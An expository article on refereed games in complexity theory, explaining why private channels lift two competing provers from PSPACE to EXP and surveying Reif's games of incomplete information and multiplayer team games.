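# Refereed games with hidden information: how private coins take competing provers from PSPACE to EXP

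## What a refereed game is and how it decides a question

In computational complexity theory, a refereed game is a contest between two players, called provers, who argue opposite answers to a yes-or-no question before a referee. The provers have unlimited computing power, while the referee must finish quickly but may toss coins. At the end, the referee names a winner and adopts that prover's answer. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) credits the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. Researchers mainly want to know which questions such a referee can settle. The answer depends heavily on how much each prover sees of the messages between the referee and the other prover.

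### Questions, time and memory

Complexity theory studies whole families of questions. For example, the family "is this number prime?" contains one question for each number. A string of symbols, the input x, specifies each question, and n is the length of x. The inputs whose answer is yes form a set called the language L. An algorithm decides L if it correctly determines whether x ∈ L for every input x.

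An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. P is the class of languages that such algorithms decide. PSPACE is the class of languages decided by algorithms that use at most polynomially many memory cells, however long they run. EXP is the class of languages decided in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to a polynomial in n. A language is in NEXP if each yes-input has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that an exponential-time algorithm can check, and no-inputs have none.

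These classes form a chain, P ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP. The first inclusion holds because a program that runs for, say, n³ steps can touch only about n³ memory cells. The second holds because a program with m bits of memory has roughly 2^m possible states and loops forever if it repeats one, so a program that halts must do so in exponential time. The last holds because a NEXP verifier can ignore the certificate and run the EXP algorithm.

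The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, implies that P and EXP differ, so PSPACE must differ from at least one of them. Nobody has proved which, but most researchers believe it differs from both. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) describes progress on separating P from PSPACE as scant over the decades, and its main result is a step forward. It shows that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, fits into memory of about √(t log t). The best earlier bound was t/log t. It follows that some problems solvable in memory s need nearly s² time. To separate P from PSPACE, the time needed would have to exceed every fixed power of s. The result is consistent with the belief that PSPACE differs from EXP, because the simulation of 2ⁿ steps still uses exponential memory, roughly 2^(n/2).

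A game that lifts a referee to PSPACE might therefore, for all that anyone has proved, lift it nowhere. A game that lifts it to EXP takes it past every deterministic polynomial-time algorithm. (For randomized algorithms even that separation lacks a proof.)

### The referee, the provers and their messages

Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, call the two players the yes-prover, who argues that x ∈ L, and the no-prover, who argues that x ∉ L. The referee and both provers see x. The referee tosses coins, computes a question for each prover and sends it. After the provers reply, the referee may compute further questions from the replies and new coins. At the end, it computes a verdict from everything it has seen. Because the referee runs in polynomial time, the number of messages and their length are polynomial in n.

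The model gives both provers unlimited computing power, so either could work out the correct answer. The referee's difficulty is that one of them has an incentive to misreport it.

A private channel carries messages between the referee and one prover that the other prover cannot read. Gutoski and Watrous include private channels in their definition of a refereed game. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys a more general framework in which the referee relays the moves and chooses how much of the play each side sees. An open game is the special case in which the referee forwards everything.

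In each round, the referee sends questions to both provers, who then answer. A turn is a message in one direction, so a round has two turns. Papers count turns differently. Gutoski and Watrous count a question and its answer as one turn, whereas Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, counts them as two. Under the two-turn convention, RG(2) is the class of languages decided by one-round refereed games, and RG(1) is the class decided by games in which each prover sends a single message without first receiving a question. RG allows polynomially many rounds. All three classes are defined with private channels and a fixed error margin.

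### Counting a win

A pure strategy fixes one answer for every situation that a prover can distinguish. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and the prover draws one of them before play begins. The tree of possible plays has exponential size, so, as Feigenbaum points out, a pure strategy does too, and a mixed strategy can have doubly exponential size.

Once both provers have chosen their strategies, the yes-prover wins with some definite probability, which takes in the provers' draws and the referee's coins. The value of the game on input x is the probability of winning that the yes-prover can guarantee:

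value(x) = max over yes-strategies, min over no-strategies, of Pr[the referee accepts x]

The game is zero-sum because one prover's gain is the other's loss. By the min-max theorem, the maximum and minimum can therefore be swapped without changing the value. If the value is 0.7, the yes-prover has a mixed strategy that wins at least 70% of the time against any strategy, and the no-prover has one that limits the yes-prover to winning at most 70% of the time, no matter how the yes-prover plays.

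Two rules connect the value to the language, which Feigenbaum calls the approximate and the exact model. The approximate model uses a fixed error margin, so the value must be at least 2/3 when x ∈ L and at most 1/3 when x ∉ L. The exact model uses an exact threshold, so the value must be at least 1/2 when x ∈ L and below 1/2, by any amount, when x ∉ L.

The difference matters in practice if the provers play the whole game afresh many times, one play after another, and the referee goes by the majority. With the fixed margin, fewer than a hundred plays bring the chance of a wrong verdict below 1%. With the exact threshold, the value on a no-input might be 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the referee may be unable to distinguish that from 1/2, because doing so takes roughly 4ⁿ plays, far more than a polynomial-time referee can run. Replaying also shows that 2/3 and 1/3 are conventional where polynomially many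 rounds are available, so 0.51 and 0.49 would define the same class.

With a fixed margin, the definition treats yes and no answers symmetrically, so swapping the provers' roles turns a game for L into a game for the inputs outside L. NEXP is not known to have this symmetry, because its certificates exist only for yes-inputs, so it would be surprising if RG equaled NEXP.

### An honest prover and a prover who wants to win

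Papers state the guarantee in two ways that sound different. Kol and Raz assume that the prover who is right follows the protocol, while the other may do anything. Gutoski describes a zero-sum game in which each side plays to win.

Suppose that x ∈ L and that the protocol prescribes a strategy h for the yes-prover that wins with probability at least 2/3 against every strategy of the no-prover. The best yes-strategy guarantees at least as much as h, so the value is at least 2/3. Conversely, if the value is at least 2/3, some mixed strategy attains it. The protocol can prescribe that strategy, and we call a prover honest if it follows it. The same argument with the roles exchanged covers x ∉ L, so the two descriptions define the same games. "Honest" does not describe a prover's character, since a prover who is right and wants to win can get no better guarantee than by playing an optimal strategy.

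The argument requires h to win against *every* opponent, because a strategy that beats only the likely opponents gives no lower bound on the game's value. A prover who is right can still lose by playing badly, for instance by relying on a wrong guess about what the other prover will do.

The honest prover's running time also matters. Kol and Raz consider a customer who sends a computation to two competing cloud services and wants the correct result as long as at least one of them is reliable, without knowing which. For a Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) of size s, their honest prover needs only time polynomial in s. An optimal strategy for an arbitrary refereed game has no such guaranteed time bound.

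On no-inputs, the referee in a refereed game has to withstand the first prover's attempts to persuade it of "yes" only when a competent second prover is there to answer them. An ordinary interactive proof has a single prover, so the referee must withstand every such attempt by itself.

### An open game, move by move

In an open game both provers see every earlier move, a condition that game theorists call perfect information. The standard example uses a quantified Boolean formula. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables by "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and a quantified one puts "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀) in front of each variable. The yes-prover, who claims that the formula is true, chooses the ∃ variables; the no-prover chooses the ∀ variables; they move in the order in which the quantifiers stand. Take

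∃a ∀b ∃c ∀d : (a ∨ c ∨ d) ∧ (a ∨ ¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c)

The referee waits until all four variables have values and then checks that every bracket contains something true.

1. The yes-prover opens with a = true. That satisfies the first two brackets at once and reduces the others to b ∨ c and ¬b ∨ ¬c, so exactly one of b and c must now be true.
2. The no-prover sets b = true.
3. The yes-prover replies c = false. (Had the no-prover set b = false, the reply would have been c = true.)
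4. The no-prover sets d = false, but d occurs only in brackets that a has already satisfied. The referee accepts.

The yes-prover would have lost by opening with a = false. The last two brackets would then hold, and the first two would shrink to c ∨ d and ¬c ∨ d. The no-prover would set d = false on the final move, and c would have to be both true and false. The yes-prover has one opening that wins against all replies, so the formula is true. By definition, the formula is true exactly when the yes-prover has a winning strategy.

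The order of moves matters. If the yes-prover had to choose c before the no-prover chose b, the no-prover would copy c's value into b and break one of the last two brackets. *PSPACE-Complete Problems*, a course text, gives a two-variable example in which every x has a y that differs from it, but no single y differs from every x. If the provers instead keep the original order but the referee hides b from the yes-prover until the end, the yes-prover can do no better than toss a coin for c, and the value drops from 1 to 1/2. This value just passes the exact threshold but satisfies neither condition of the fixed margin.

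Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in *Alternation* (1981) that open games of polynomial length decide exactly PSPACE. They worked with alternating Turing machines, whose states are each labelled "existential" or "universal". The blog Computational Complexity (2006) explains such a machine as a game in which one player picks the next step at existential states and the other picks it at universal states. The machine accepts if the first player has a winning strategy.

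One half of the theorem bounds the power of open games by showing that an algorithm can find the winner with polynomial memory, however long it runs. The algorithm searches the tree of possible plays one branch at a time, storing only the current position and the path that led there. The game above has 16 possible endings, and a game with n variables has 2ⁿ, but the path never takes more than n bits.

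The other half turns any computation in polynomial memory into an open game. Say the machine uses memory S, and call a full record of its state and memory at one moment a snapshot. The yes-prover claims that the machine gets from its starting snapshot to an accepting one within some exponential number of steps, and names the snapshot halfway. The no-prover picks the half it disputes, the yes-prover names the midpoint of that half, and so on. If the claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint the yes-prover names, and the no-prover picks that half. If the claim is true, the yes-prover names true midpoints, so either half the no-prover picks is also true. A dispute over 2¹⁰⁰ steps comes down to a single step after 100 challenges, and the referee checks that step against the machine's rules. The number of challenges and the length of each snapshot both grow in proportion to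 S, so the whole exchange has length of order S².

Open games can reach EXP, but only by lasting longer. Chandra and colleagues showed that alternating machines with polynomial *memory* decide exactly EXP, and the corresponding games have positions of polynomial size and may run for exponentially many moves. Feigenbaum's survey lists several changes to the polynomial-length open game that leave the class at PSPACE, including replacing the no-prover with random moves, demanding a fixed error margin, and letting the referee read only a constant number of bits of the transcript. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, asked what happens when the players instead lose some of their information or memory.

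Refereed games with polynomially many rounds, private channels and a fixed error margin decide exactly the problems in EXP. Koller and Megiddo showed that exponential time is enough to judge these games, and Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that every problem in EXP has such a game. Feige and Kilian also proved that games with a single private round and the same error margin decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class that long open games decide.

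## What to hide: late coins, private coins and private channels

Hiding a referee's randomness can mean any of three arrangements. The referee can toss coins publicly, but only after a prover has committed to an answer. It can toss coins early and hide the results from both provers until the end. Or it can use a private channel to show one prover a question or an answer that the other never sees. A private channel can hide something even if the referee tosses no coins, as when the referee hid the value of b in the formula game above.

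With polynomially many rounds and a fixed error margin, private channels expand the class of problems the referee can decide from PSPACE to EXP. Late coins do not expand it, and neither do coins hidden from both provers, as long as the provers take turns and see the same messages. The difference comes from how an algorithm finds the value of an open game.

### Computing the value of an open game

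Suppose that the referee of an open game tosses coins during play and both provers see each coin as it falls. Define the value of a position as the yes-prover's chance of winning from there if both sides play as well as possible. An algorithm can compute it from the positions one step later:

- At the end of a play, the value is 1 if the referee accepts and 0 if it rejects.
- Where the yes-prover moves, the value is the maximum over its possible moves.
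- Where the no-prover moves, the value is the minimum.
- Where the referee tosses a coin, the value is the average of the two outcomes.

The algorithm works depth first, one branch at a time, like the search that finds the winner of a coin-free open game. For each position on the current path, it stores a running maximum, minimum or sum and which branch comes next. Once it has a position's value, it erases everything it stored for the positions below.

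Suppose a play consists of T bits, r of which are coins. The path then has at most T steps, and every value is a multiple of 2⁻ʳ that takes about r bits to write down. The computation therefore needs roughly T × r bits of memory, although it may visit 2ᵀ endings. *Lecture Notes 22*, a course text, uses the same traversal for interactive proofs with one prover.

The algorithm finds the value exactly, so it works for the exact threshold as well as for the fixed margin. Public-coin refereed games therefore decide only problems in PSPACE. Open games without coins already decide every problem in PSPACE, so the class of problems decided by public-coin refereed games equals PSPACE, as the catalogue entry *RG* records.

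### Games against nature

In *Games against nature*, Papadimitriou (1985) studied open games in which coin tosses replace the no-prover. If coins choose b and d in the four-variable formula above, opening with a = true still wins every time. Opening with a = false, which lost to a competent no-prover, now wins half the time, when d comes up true. The algorithm takes the larger of 1 and 1/2, so the game has value 1.

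Papadimitriou proved that such games still decide exactly PSPACE when the opponent moves at random and the exact threshold is used. The algorithm above gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, take a quantified formula with k ∀-variables and let coins set them. If the formula is true, the yes-prover can win with certainty. If it is false, every yes-prover strategy loses on at least one of the 2ᵏ outcomes, so the yes-prover wins with probability at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Let the referee toss one extra coin and reject on tails. This halves both probabilities, so the value is exactly 1/2 for a true formula and at most 1/2 − 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ for a false one.

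With 50 ∀-variables, that difference can be smaller than 10⁻¹⁵, so the argument doesn't cover games with a fixed margin. Babai and Moran's Arthur-Merlin games are games against nature that require a fixed margin. They also decide exactly PSPACE, by a proof that depends on late coins and that Feigenbaum credits to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir.

### Coins that fall after a prover has committed

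The central step of that proof is the sumcheck protocol. A prover claims that a polynomial F in n variables, of degree at most d, sums to some number k over all 0/1 inputs, with arithmetic modulo a large prime p. Checking this directly would take 2ⁿ evaluations. The protocol removes one variable at a time:

1. The prover sends a one-variable polynomial g*. It claims that g* is the true polynomial g, which results from summing F over all the variables but one.
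2. The referee checks that g*(0) + g*(1) = k.
3. The referee draws a random number r between 0 and p − 1, announces it, and asks the prover to justify the value g*(r) in the same way.

When one variable remains, the referee can check the claim directly. If the original claim is false, the prover must send a false g* to pass the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, so the new claim is true with probability at most d/p. Over n steps, the referee accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/p. With 100 variables, degree 1,000 and a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, this bound is less than 10⁻²⁵. Shamir's theorem extends the method from sums to formulas with alternating quantifiers, which covers all of PSPACE.

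The protocol would fail if the referee announced r before the prover sent g*. The prover could then choose a false polynomial that passes the check and agrees with g at r, and every later claim would be true. The referee only has to draw r after receiving g*, and can then reveal it. In the game tree, a late coin is an ordinary averaging step below the prover's move, so the depth-first algorithm handles it without change.

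Late coins can also let the referee read much less. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) let two provers finish an open debate before the referee tosses coins to choose which bits of the transcript to read. About log n coins and a constant number of bits are enough for every language in PSPACE. The provers must encode their moves in a special way, and they must not know the coins in advance, or a dishonest prover could tailor the few bits the referee will read. *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, also by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, obtains the same result with a no-prover that moves at random.

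### A coin that the no-prover must guess

Suppose the referee tosses a fair coin and shows nobody the result. The no-prover guesses heads or tails and wins if the guess is right; otherwise the yes-prover wins.

The depth-first algorithm starts with the branch where the coin shows heads. The no-prover can guess heads, which gives the yes-prover 0, or tails, which gives it 1, so the minimum is 0. In the tails branch, the no-prover guesses tails and the minimum is again 0. The algorithm therefore computes an average of 0, which would mean that the yes-prover never wins. But the yes-prover wins half the time, whatever the no-prover does.

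The algorithm has let the no-prover guess heads in one branch and tails in the other, but the no-prover cannot tell the branches apart. The two positions belong to one information set, and a player must act the same way throughout an information set. If the no-prover guesses heads in both positions or tails in both, the yes-prover's chance is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, and guessing at random gives the same result. Under the exact threshold, the error reverses the verdict, because the correct value of 1/2 counts as yes and the algorithm's value of 0 counts as no.

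This game is easy to repair, because a coin that influences nothing until the end is equivalent to a late coin. Nobody acts on the coin before the guess, so the algorithm can move the toss to after the guess. The no-prover then chooses between two moves that each average 1/2, so the minimum is 1/2.

The repair needs more work if the referee's questions depend on its hidden coins, since each question may then reveal something about them. If the provers take turns and both see every message, the algorithm can build a tree from the messages alone. Where the referee asks a question, the algorithm weights each possible question by the share of the remaining coin strings that would produce it. A coin string remains possible if a referee using it would have asked every question so far. The provers' answers do not themselves rule out any strings, because the provers know nothing about the coins beyond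 what the messages reveal. The algorithm can count the remaining strings by testing every coin string one at a time, reusing the same memory. At the end of a play, it averages the verdict over the strings that are still possible.

Each position in the new tree contains only what both provers know, so each information set has a single position. Evaluating the tree with maximum, minimum and average again gives the correct value in polynomial memory. Hiding coins from both provers therefore leaves the class at PSPACE if everything else is open.

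### Why one prover gains nothing from private coins

The prover in a single-prover interactive proof sees every message, so the same counting shows that private-coin proofs stay within PSPACE. Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) showed in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* that public coins can replace private ones in any such proof. Leshkowitz (2017) states in *On Round Complexity and Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs* that this replacement adds at most two rounds.

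The result is surprising because some proofs seem to depend on secrecy. Two graphs (networks of points and lines) are isomorphic if relabeling the points of one produces the other. To test whether two graphs are not isomorphic, the verifier, who plays the referee's role when there is only one prover, secretly flips a coin to pick one of them, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it picked. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell. If they are, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover is right half the time. A prover who saw the coin would be right in both cases, so the test could not distinguish them.

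*On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (Arnon and Rothblum, 2021) uses this example to explain the conversion. If neither graph has any symmetry, the n! ways of labeling its n points all give different graphs. The verifier in the secret test could then send any of 2·n! different graphs if the originals are not isomorphic, but only n! if they are. The prover now has to show that the set of possible messages is large, which the verifier can test with public coins.

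Running five copies of the test in parallel raises the ratio between the two sizes from 2 to 32. The verifier publicly draws a random hash function, which scatters the possible messages over 2ᵏ slots, and names one slot. The prover must find a possible message in that slot and reveal the choices and relabelings that produce it, so the verifier can check it. The verifier sets k so that the larger set would put between four and eight messages in a slot on average. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the slot contains a message with probability at least 3/4, by a standard variance bound. If they are isomorphic, the average is at most 8/32, so the prover succeeds with probability at most 1/4. The prover can safely see the hash function and the slot because the input has already fixed the size of the set.

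For longer proofs, the prover must show that many of the verifier's coin strings would lead to acceptance. According to Leshkowitz, Goldwasser and Sipser group the verifier's possible messages by how many accepting coin strings support each one. The verifier uses public coins to sample a message from the heaviest group, meaning the one with the most accepting coin strings in total, and they repeat the argument for the remaining rounds. Each round shrinks the gap between yes-inputs and no-inputs by a factor of order n, so the original proof needs a very large gap. Leshkowitz's version picks a group with probability proportional to its weight and loses only a constant factor per round. According to Sudan and Glasser (2007), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, the public-coin proof can also accept every yes-input with certainty.

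Private coins can still be worth having when computing resources are limited, because converting to public coins may slow the honest prover down by more than any polynomial factor. Arnon and Rothblum show that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no general conversion that uses the original prover and verifier only as black boxes can avoid this slowdown. This holds even if the original honest prover runs in polynomial time.

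The theorem also assumes a verifier with polynomial memory. Condon's *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* describes a protocol by Dwork and Stockmeyer in which a verifier with a small, fixed memory recognizes palindromes. The prover sends the input repeatedly. Each time, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to compare what it receives with the input read forwards or backwards. If the input is not a palindrome, no string matches both readings, so the verifier catches the prover with probability at least 1/2 on each pass. A prover who saw the coin would send whichever reading matched. With logarithmic memory and no time limit, public-coin proofs decide exactly P, while private-coin proofs decide at least everything in EXP. Since P and EXP differ, hiding the coins provably adds power in that setting.

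### Provers who know different things

In a variant of the guessing game, the referee shows the coin to the yes-prover over a private channel. The yes-prover must then say "A" or "B", and the no-prover hears the word before guessing.

The depth-first algorithm again returns 0, but this time moving the toss does not help. The toss cannot come after the yes-prover's move, because the yes-prover may choose its message based on the coin. A tree built only from the messages that both provers see would leave out the result of the toss, which the yes-prover knows. The provers also have different information sets, because the yes-prover can tell "A after heads" from "A after tails" and the no-prover cannot. *Partial Observation Stochastic Games* describes such differences as the typical case when players see only part of the state.

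The value of saying "A" after heads depends on what the yes-prover would say after tails. If it would also say "A", the word reveals nothing about the coin, and the yes-prover wins half the time. If it would say "B", the word reveals the coin, and the yes-prover always loses. The best plan is to say the same word in both cases, which gives the game a value of 1/2. Saying "A" therefore has no value within the heads branch alone. The depth-first algorithm cannot compare the two plans, because it computes a single number for each branch and erases the rest.

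A correct algorithm has to keep the branches linked, as Koller and Megiddo's exponential-time method does for whole strategies at once. Depth-first search also fails on one-round games with a fixed error margin, yet those games stay within PSPACE, so its failure alone does not prove that private channels add power. The evidence for added power is Feige and Kilian's many-round protocol for EXP. If someone found a counterpart of Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion that turned every many-round game with private channels into a public-coin game of polynomial length, PSPACE would equal EXP.

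## Judging by certain victory: Reif's games of incomplete information

In the first complexity theory of hidden information in games, the question was whether the yes-prover has a pure strategy that wins every play, even when the no-prover makes lucky guesses. This rule uses neither the fixed error margin nor the exact threshold. Under it, hidden positions make a game much harder to judge when only its memory is limited, but no harder when its length is polynomial.

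Jones (1977) gave an early example in *Blindfold Games are Harder than Games with Perfect Information*, using a game with a single token on a graph. Deciding who can force a win takes only polynomial time when the players see everything, but the blindfold version requires polynomial memory and so probably more than polynomial time. Reif (1979), in *Universal games of incomplete information*, built a general theory of two-player games with private positions. Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, gave asymptotically optimal algorithms for judging such games when the games' memory is limited.

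### Private and blind alternation

In the alternating machines of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, both players see the whole memory. Reif's private alternating Turing machine adds a tape and state information that only the no-prover can read or change. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz spell out in *The Complexity of Debate Checking* that the yes-prover's available moves must not depend on this private memory or change it.

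The machine accepts if the yes-prover, which remembers everything it has seen, has a pure strategy that wins every play. In a blind alternating machine, the no-prover cannot change the shared memory, so the yes-prover learns nothing from its opponent's moves.

Suppose the no-prover secretly writes down a number from 1 to 8. The yes-prover asks yes-or-no questions, which the no-prover must answer truthfully, and wins by then naming the number. With three questions, the yes-prover can halve the possibilities each time and always win. With two questions, two numbers may remain, and the yes-prover has to guess between them, so neither prover is certain to win. A private alternating machine still rejects, which makes certain victory a poor rule for judging games that neither side can force.

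Under this rule, it also doesn't matter how much the no-prover sees. A strategy that wins every play must beat the moves an all-seeing opponent would choose, because an opponent who sees less could make the same moves by luck. *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* (Reif and Peterson, 1981) therefore replaces the whole opposing side with a single player who sees everything, without changing the answer. That player can also choose how the referee's private coins fall, because the yes-prover has to win whatever the outcome.

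### Tracking the possible positions

Reif's algorithm converts the hidden game into an open one. It keeps track of the set of positions that the yes-prover, given what it has seen, must consider possible. The blog note *On Reif's algorithm for games of incomplete information* writes out the procedure for games in which a player who cannot move loses:

1. Start with the set that contains only the opening position.
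2. List all positions that one move can reach from the current set, and group them by what the yes-prover would see.
3. On the yes-prover's turn, declare the yes-prover the loser if any position in the set leaves it without a move. Otherwise, let it choose one of the groups.
4. On the no-prover's turn, declare the yes-prover the winner if every position in the set leaves the no-prover without a move. Otherwise, let the no-prover choose a group.
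5. Make the chosen group the new set and return to step 2.

In the number game, the set shrinks from eight possibilities to four, two and one.

Both players can work out the current set, so the game of sets has no hidden information. An algorithm can solve it by working backwards. It starts by marking the sets where the yes-prover has already won. It then marks each set from which the yes-prover can move to a marked set, or from which the no-prover must move to one. It repeats this step until it finds no new sets to mark.

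The algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of sets of positions. A machine with S bits of memory has roughly 2^S positions and therefore up to 2^(2^S) sets, so the running time is doubly exponential in S. Ten bits give 1,024 positions but more than 10³⁰⁸ sets. Reif proved that this running time is optimal, because some games with private positions are as hard as any problem solvable in doubly exponential time.

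The same jump appears when the input lists a game's positions one by one. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, study whether a player can force the play to reach a target. This problem is complete for P if the player sees everything, and complete for EXP otherwise. (A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it.) Their algorithm avoids listing every set of positions the player might be in. A player who can win from one such set can also win from any subset of it, because it then knows more, so the algorithm stores only the largest winning sets. This can save a lot of work, but the worst case is still exponential.

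Blindfold games are easier to judge. The yes-prover receives no information during play, so its strategy is a list of moves, and that list determines how the set of possible positions changes. An algorithm can guess the moves one at a time while storing only the current set, with one bit for each of the 2^S positions. By Savitch's theorem, a systematic search can replace the guessing while at most squaring the memory. The memory needed is still exponential in S, which Reif proved is optimal.

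The algorithm lets the yes-prover choose what it will see next, whereas a real player chooses a move. Reif's definition of a game includes two axioms that make the choices equivalent:

- A player's move cannot change any part of the position that this player cannot see.
- If two positions look the same to the player whose turn it is, and both allow a move, they must offer the same visible results.

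Each position in the set then has exactly one successor that fits the yes-prover's choice.

The blog note gives an example in which the algorithm fails without the second axiom. The no-prover secretly moves to a top or a bottom position, which look the same to the yes-prover. The only move from the top leaves the no-prover stuck. The only move from the bottom has a different visible result and leaves the yes-prover stuck, so the no-prover can win by going to the bottom. But the algorithm lets the yes-prover choose to see the top position's result. It then discards the bottom position and returns the wrong winner.

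Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the problem by making the same actions available to the player in every position. A refereed game can do the same by letting each prover send any answer of the permitted length.

### Why short games stay within PSPACE

The algorithm does not need to store these sets when the game has polynomial length. Demirci and colleagues use a method similar to one in Peterson and Reif (1979), *Multiple-person alternation*, which postpones the no-prover's hidden moves until the end.

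In the number game, the no-prover could leave its paper blank, answer each question as it likes, and then write down a number that fits the answers. This would not help it against a yes-prover with a certain win, because the yes-prover's strategy beats every number that fits.

The algorithm explores the possible records of what the yes-prover has seen and done:

- Where the yes-prover must act, at least one action has to lead to a certain win.
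- Where the yes-prover is about to see something new, every possible observation has to lead to a certain win.
- At the end, the algorithm goes through every hidden play, meaning every combination of secret moves and private coins, that is consistent with the record. The yes-prover has to win all of them.

If no hidden play fits a record, the last condition holds automatically, so the no-prover gains nothing from impossible observations.

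If all the moves and coins in a play take T bits, the current record and the hidden play that the algorithm is checking each take at most about T bits. The algorithm can erase each hidden play before trying the next, so it needs only polynomial memory if T is polynomial and the referee runs in polynomial time. Open games of this length already decide every problem in PSPACE, so short games with hidden positions, judged by certain victory, decide exactly PSPACE.

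For 100-bit numbers and 100 questions, the set of possible numbers starts with 2¹⁰⁰ members. The algorithm stores the questions and answers instead of this set, because they describe it completely. In a long game, the record of questions and answers can become exponentially long or longer, so the algorithm has to store the set.

The method relies on perfect recall. Each choice may depend on the yes-prover's whole record, so the algorithm can make that choice at one place in the search without matching it to a choice elsewhere. In the earlier game where the yes-prover says "A" or "B", the branches were linked because the no-prover did not know the coin. Under certain victory, it no longer matters whether the no-prover knows the coin, so the branches are no longer linked.

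The table below compares the problems these games decide under different limits. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable in exponential memory. Σ₂P contains questions of the form "is there a string y such that every string z passes this polynomial-time test?"

| What the yes-prover sees of the no-prover's moves | Logarithmic memory | Polynomial memory | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | P | EXP | PSPACE |
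| Nothing | PSPACE | EXPSPACE | Σ₂P |
| Some of them | EXP | Doubly exponential time | PSPACE |

In short blindfold games, the string y is the yes-prover's list of moves, and z is the hidden play. Σ₂P lies inside PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is smaller. Blindfolding the yes-prover therefore makes short games no harder to judge, and possibly easier, but it appears to make memory-limited games harder.

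The table also shows that private positions can produce EXP with only logarithmic memory, but those games may last for exponentially many moves, far more than a polynomial-time referee can follow.

In his 1979 summary, Reif relates the time and memory of private alternating machines to deterministic time "with single and double exponential jumps". If this meant that polynomial time on such a machine is exactly as powerful as deterministic exponential time, short games would decide EXP, and the argument above would imply PSPACE = EXP, which nobody has proved. A single exponential is a safe upper bound on the time needed to judge these games, but it does not characterize their power.

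Demirci and colleagues derive a more precise theorem from Reif's 1984 paper. A private alternating machine that runs for time T can decide only problems solvable in memory of order T. Conversely, such a machine can decide in time of order T² every problem that a nondeterministic machine, which may guess, can solve in memory T. Together, the two bounds imply that private alternating machines running in polynomial time decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

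A small probability of error need not change this either. Demirci and colleagues also study debates in which a polynomial-time verifier sends no messages and may toss coins while it reads the transcript. The no-prover can hide messages from the yes-prover, who must use a pure strategy. With a fixed error margin, these debates still decide exactly PSPACE. At the end of each record, an algorithm can calculate the verifier's acceptance probability for every hidden play and take the lowest.

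Unlike these debates, Feige and Kilian's games for EXP let the referee send private questions and the provers use mixed strategies. Hidden positions alone are therefore not enough to take a short game from PSPACE to EXP.

### Teams with different views

Peterson and Reif extended the theory to teams and called the result multiple-person alternation. A team has several yes-provers, each with its own view of the game. They can agree on strategies beforehand, but during play they can communicate only through moves that their teammates see. The question is again whether they have strategies that win every play. Teammates who see the same things can act as one player, so the difficulty of deciding this depends on how many different views the team has.

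A team is hierarchical if its members can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. Reif and Peterson judge these games by applying the set construction repeatedly. They start with the best-informed teammate who does not see everything, and replace positions with sets of positions that this teammate considers possible. In the new game, that teammate has perfect information. They then do the same for the next view, which produces sets of sets, and so on. Each application adds an exponential to the memory needed, and solving the final open game adds an exponential to the time.

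*Decision algorithms for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (Peterson, Reif and Azhar, 2002) states the resulting bounds. Deciding a game with k limited views takes time of k + 1 repeated exponentials of the game's memory. For blindfold teams, it takes memory of k repeated exponentials. With logarithmic memory, one limited view gives EXP, two give doubly exponential time and three give triply exponential time. The companion paper, *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (2001), proves that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

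If two teammates each see something the other does not, the outcome can be undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every game. This can happen with only three players and a fixed amount of memory. Peterson and Reif claimed this in 1979, and Demaine and Hearn, in *Constraint Logic*, repaired the argument for players who take turns in a fixed order.

In the proof, the two teammates must separately dictate the successive snapshots of an arbitrary Turing machine's run, one symbol at a time, until the machine accepts. Their opponent cannot store a whole snapshot, but it can compare the two dictations as they arrive. If both teammates are on the same snapshot, the opponent can check that their symbols agree. If one is exactly one snapshot ahead, it can check a few neighboring symbols at a time against the machine's rules. Neither teammate knows which check is under way, so any error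 risks detection. The team can guarantee a win exactly when the machine accepts, and no algorithm can decide that for all machines.

When turns follow a fixed order, the original version gives the teammates too much information. Each can count how many symbols the other has dictated, and the one who is behind knows that the opponent cannot check its next steps. Demaine and Hearn have each teammate dictate two independent copies of the run. On every turn, the opponent privately tells each teammate which copy to continue, so neither can rule out a check. They also found that TEAM-PEEK, a formula game, is decidable as defined when a team plays a single opponent, although Peterson and Reif had claimed it was undecidable. Players may change all their variables in one turn, so the opponent can always undo a threat unless the team has already won.

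A game with finitely many positions can be undecidable. Some position must eventually repeat, but the teammates cannot tell when it has, so they may need to remember the entire history, and the game does not limit how much they can remember.

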